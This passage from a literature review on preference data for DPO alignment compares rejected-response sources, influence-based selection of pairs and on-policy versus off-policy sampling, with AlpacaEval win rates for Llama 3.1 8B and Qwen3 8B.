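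These results complicate the claim that rejected responses matter little. Replacing the worst rejected responses with nearly the best ones changed the AlpacaEval 2 score by 3 points, while taking a tenth of the rejected responses from the model itself changed it by 5. The source of a rejected response may matter more than its quality, which would fit the argument that training should correct mistakes the model actually makes.

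### The value of a pair for a particular model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the value of a preference pair depends on the model being trained. They measure a pair's influence by comparing the direction in which it would move the model's parameters with the average direction for a set of validation pairs. Both directions depend on the current parameters, so the same pair can score high for one model and low for another.

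They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Low-influence pairs made the models worse on held-out pairs, as expected. High-influence pairs helped at first but then caused overfitting, and the middle third worked best.

Computing exact influence scores took about 10 hours for a one-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two quantities that take about five minutes in total to compute. The first is how much lower a pair's loss is under a model trained on the validation set, and the second is the pair's implicit reward margin. Their method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both. The table gives win rates against each SFT model on AlpacaEval.

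| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All UltraFeedback training pairs | 78.41% | 63.85% |
| Random 64% | 75.93% | 64.12% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 score | 81.09% | 63.81% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.76% | 69.35% |
| 64% selected for the model in training | 87.08% | 71.52% |
| The pairs that this selection left out | 61.15% | 58.33% |
| New pairs sampled from the SFT model | 84.84% | 74.07% |

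The new pairs in the last row come from RS-DPO, which samples responses from the SFT model. Well-chosen pairs from other models beat them in six of eight comparisons, across four sets of test prompts and both models. Selecting pairs for a particular model can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of off-policy data, at least compared with a single round of sampling.

The selected pairs' lead over the discarded ones may partly reflect size, because the discarded set was only about half as large. The evidence that a pair can help one model and harm another is mostly indirect. The method selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. Training each model on the pairs selected for another would test this more directly.

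### Reconciling these results with the case for on-policy sampling

The quality of a model's existing responses explains many of the differences. Lanchantin and colleagues, who provide the strongest controlled evidence for fresh samples in chat, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained extensively. Sun and colleagues also found that the similar Llama 3 8B Instruct did better with its own samples. Zephyr's SFT model gained at first from both its own samples and other models' responses, and its own samples became the better source only after a round of training on UltraFeedback.

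This seems to contradict Tajwar and colleagues, who found that fresh samples help most when the best responses are far from what the model usually writes. Their clearest case was a task that rewarded short responses. Some samples are always a little shorter than others, so the model can improve in small steps. A weak chat model may not be able to do this, because its samples can all fail in similar ways. If so, on-policy sampling is the better choice for reaching distant responses only when some of the model's own samples are closer to them than others.

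Tang and colleagues found that pairs work poorly when neither response is close to what the SFT model would write, and Geng and colleagues' two failed pairings fit this finding. But neither response in the successful Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs came from the student, though the 3B model was about as capable as the student. So it is unclear whether a useful response has to be similar to the student's in wording or only in quality. Measuring how probable the Qwen responses were under the student would help settle this.

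The findings on the chosen response are harder to reconcile. Pan and colleagues found large gains from improving it, while Geng and colleagues found almost none once it matched the student's own level. Both used DPO on the same Tülu 3 SFT model, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement. The results would agree if most of Pan and colleagues' lower-quality responses were worse than the student's own. The choice of benchmarks may also contribute, since with the gap held constant, better chosen responses added up to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but at most 3 on GSM8K and MMLU.

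Geng and colleagues mainly compared weak pairs with data from stronger models, so matching Tülu 3 doesn't show that weak pairs are as good as repeated on-policy sampling. In their closest test of this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. A fuller test would train the Tülu 3 SFT model on fresh samples of its own for the same prompts, with GPT-4o labelling both those samples and the Qwen pairs.
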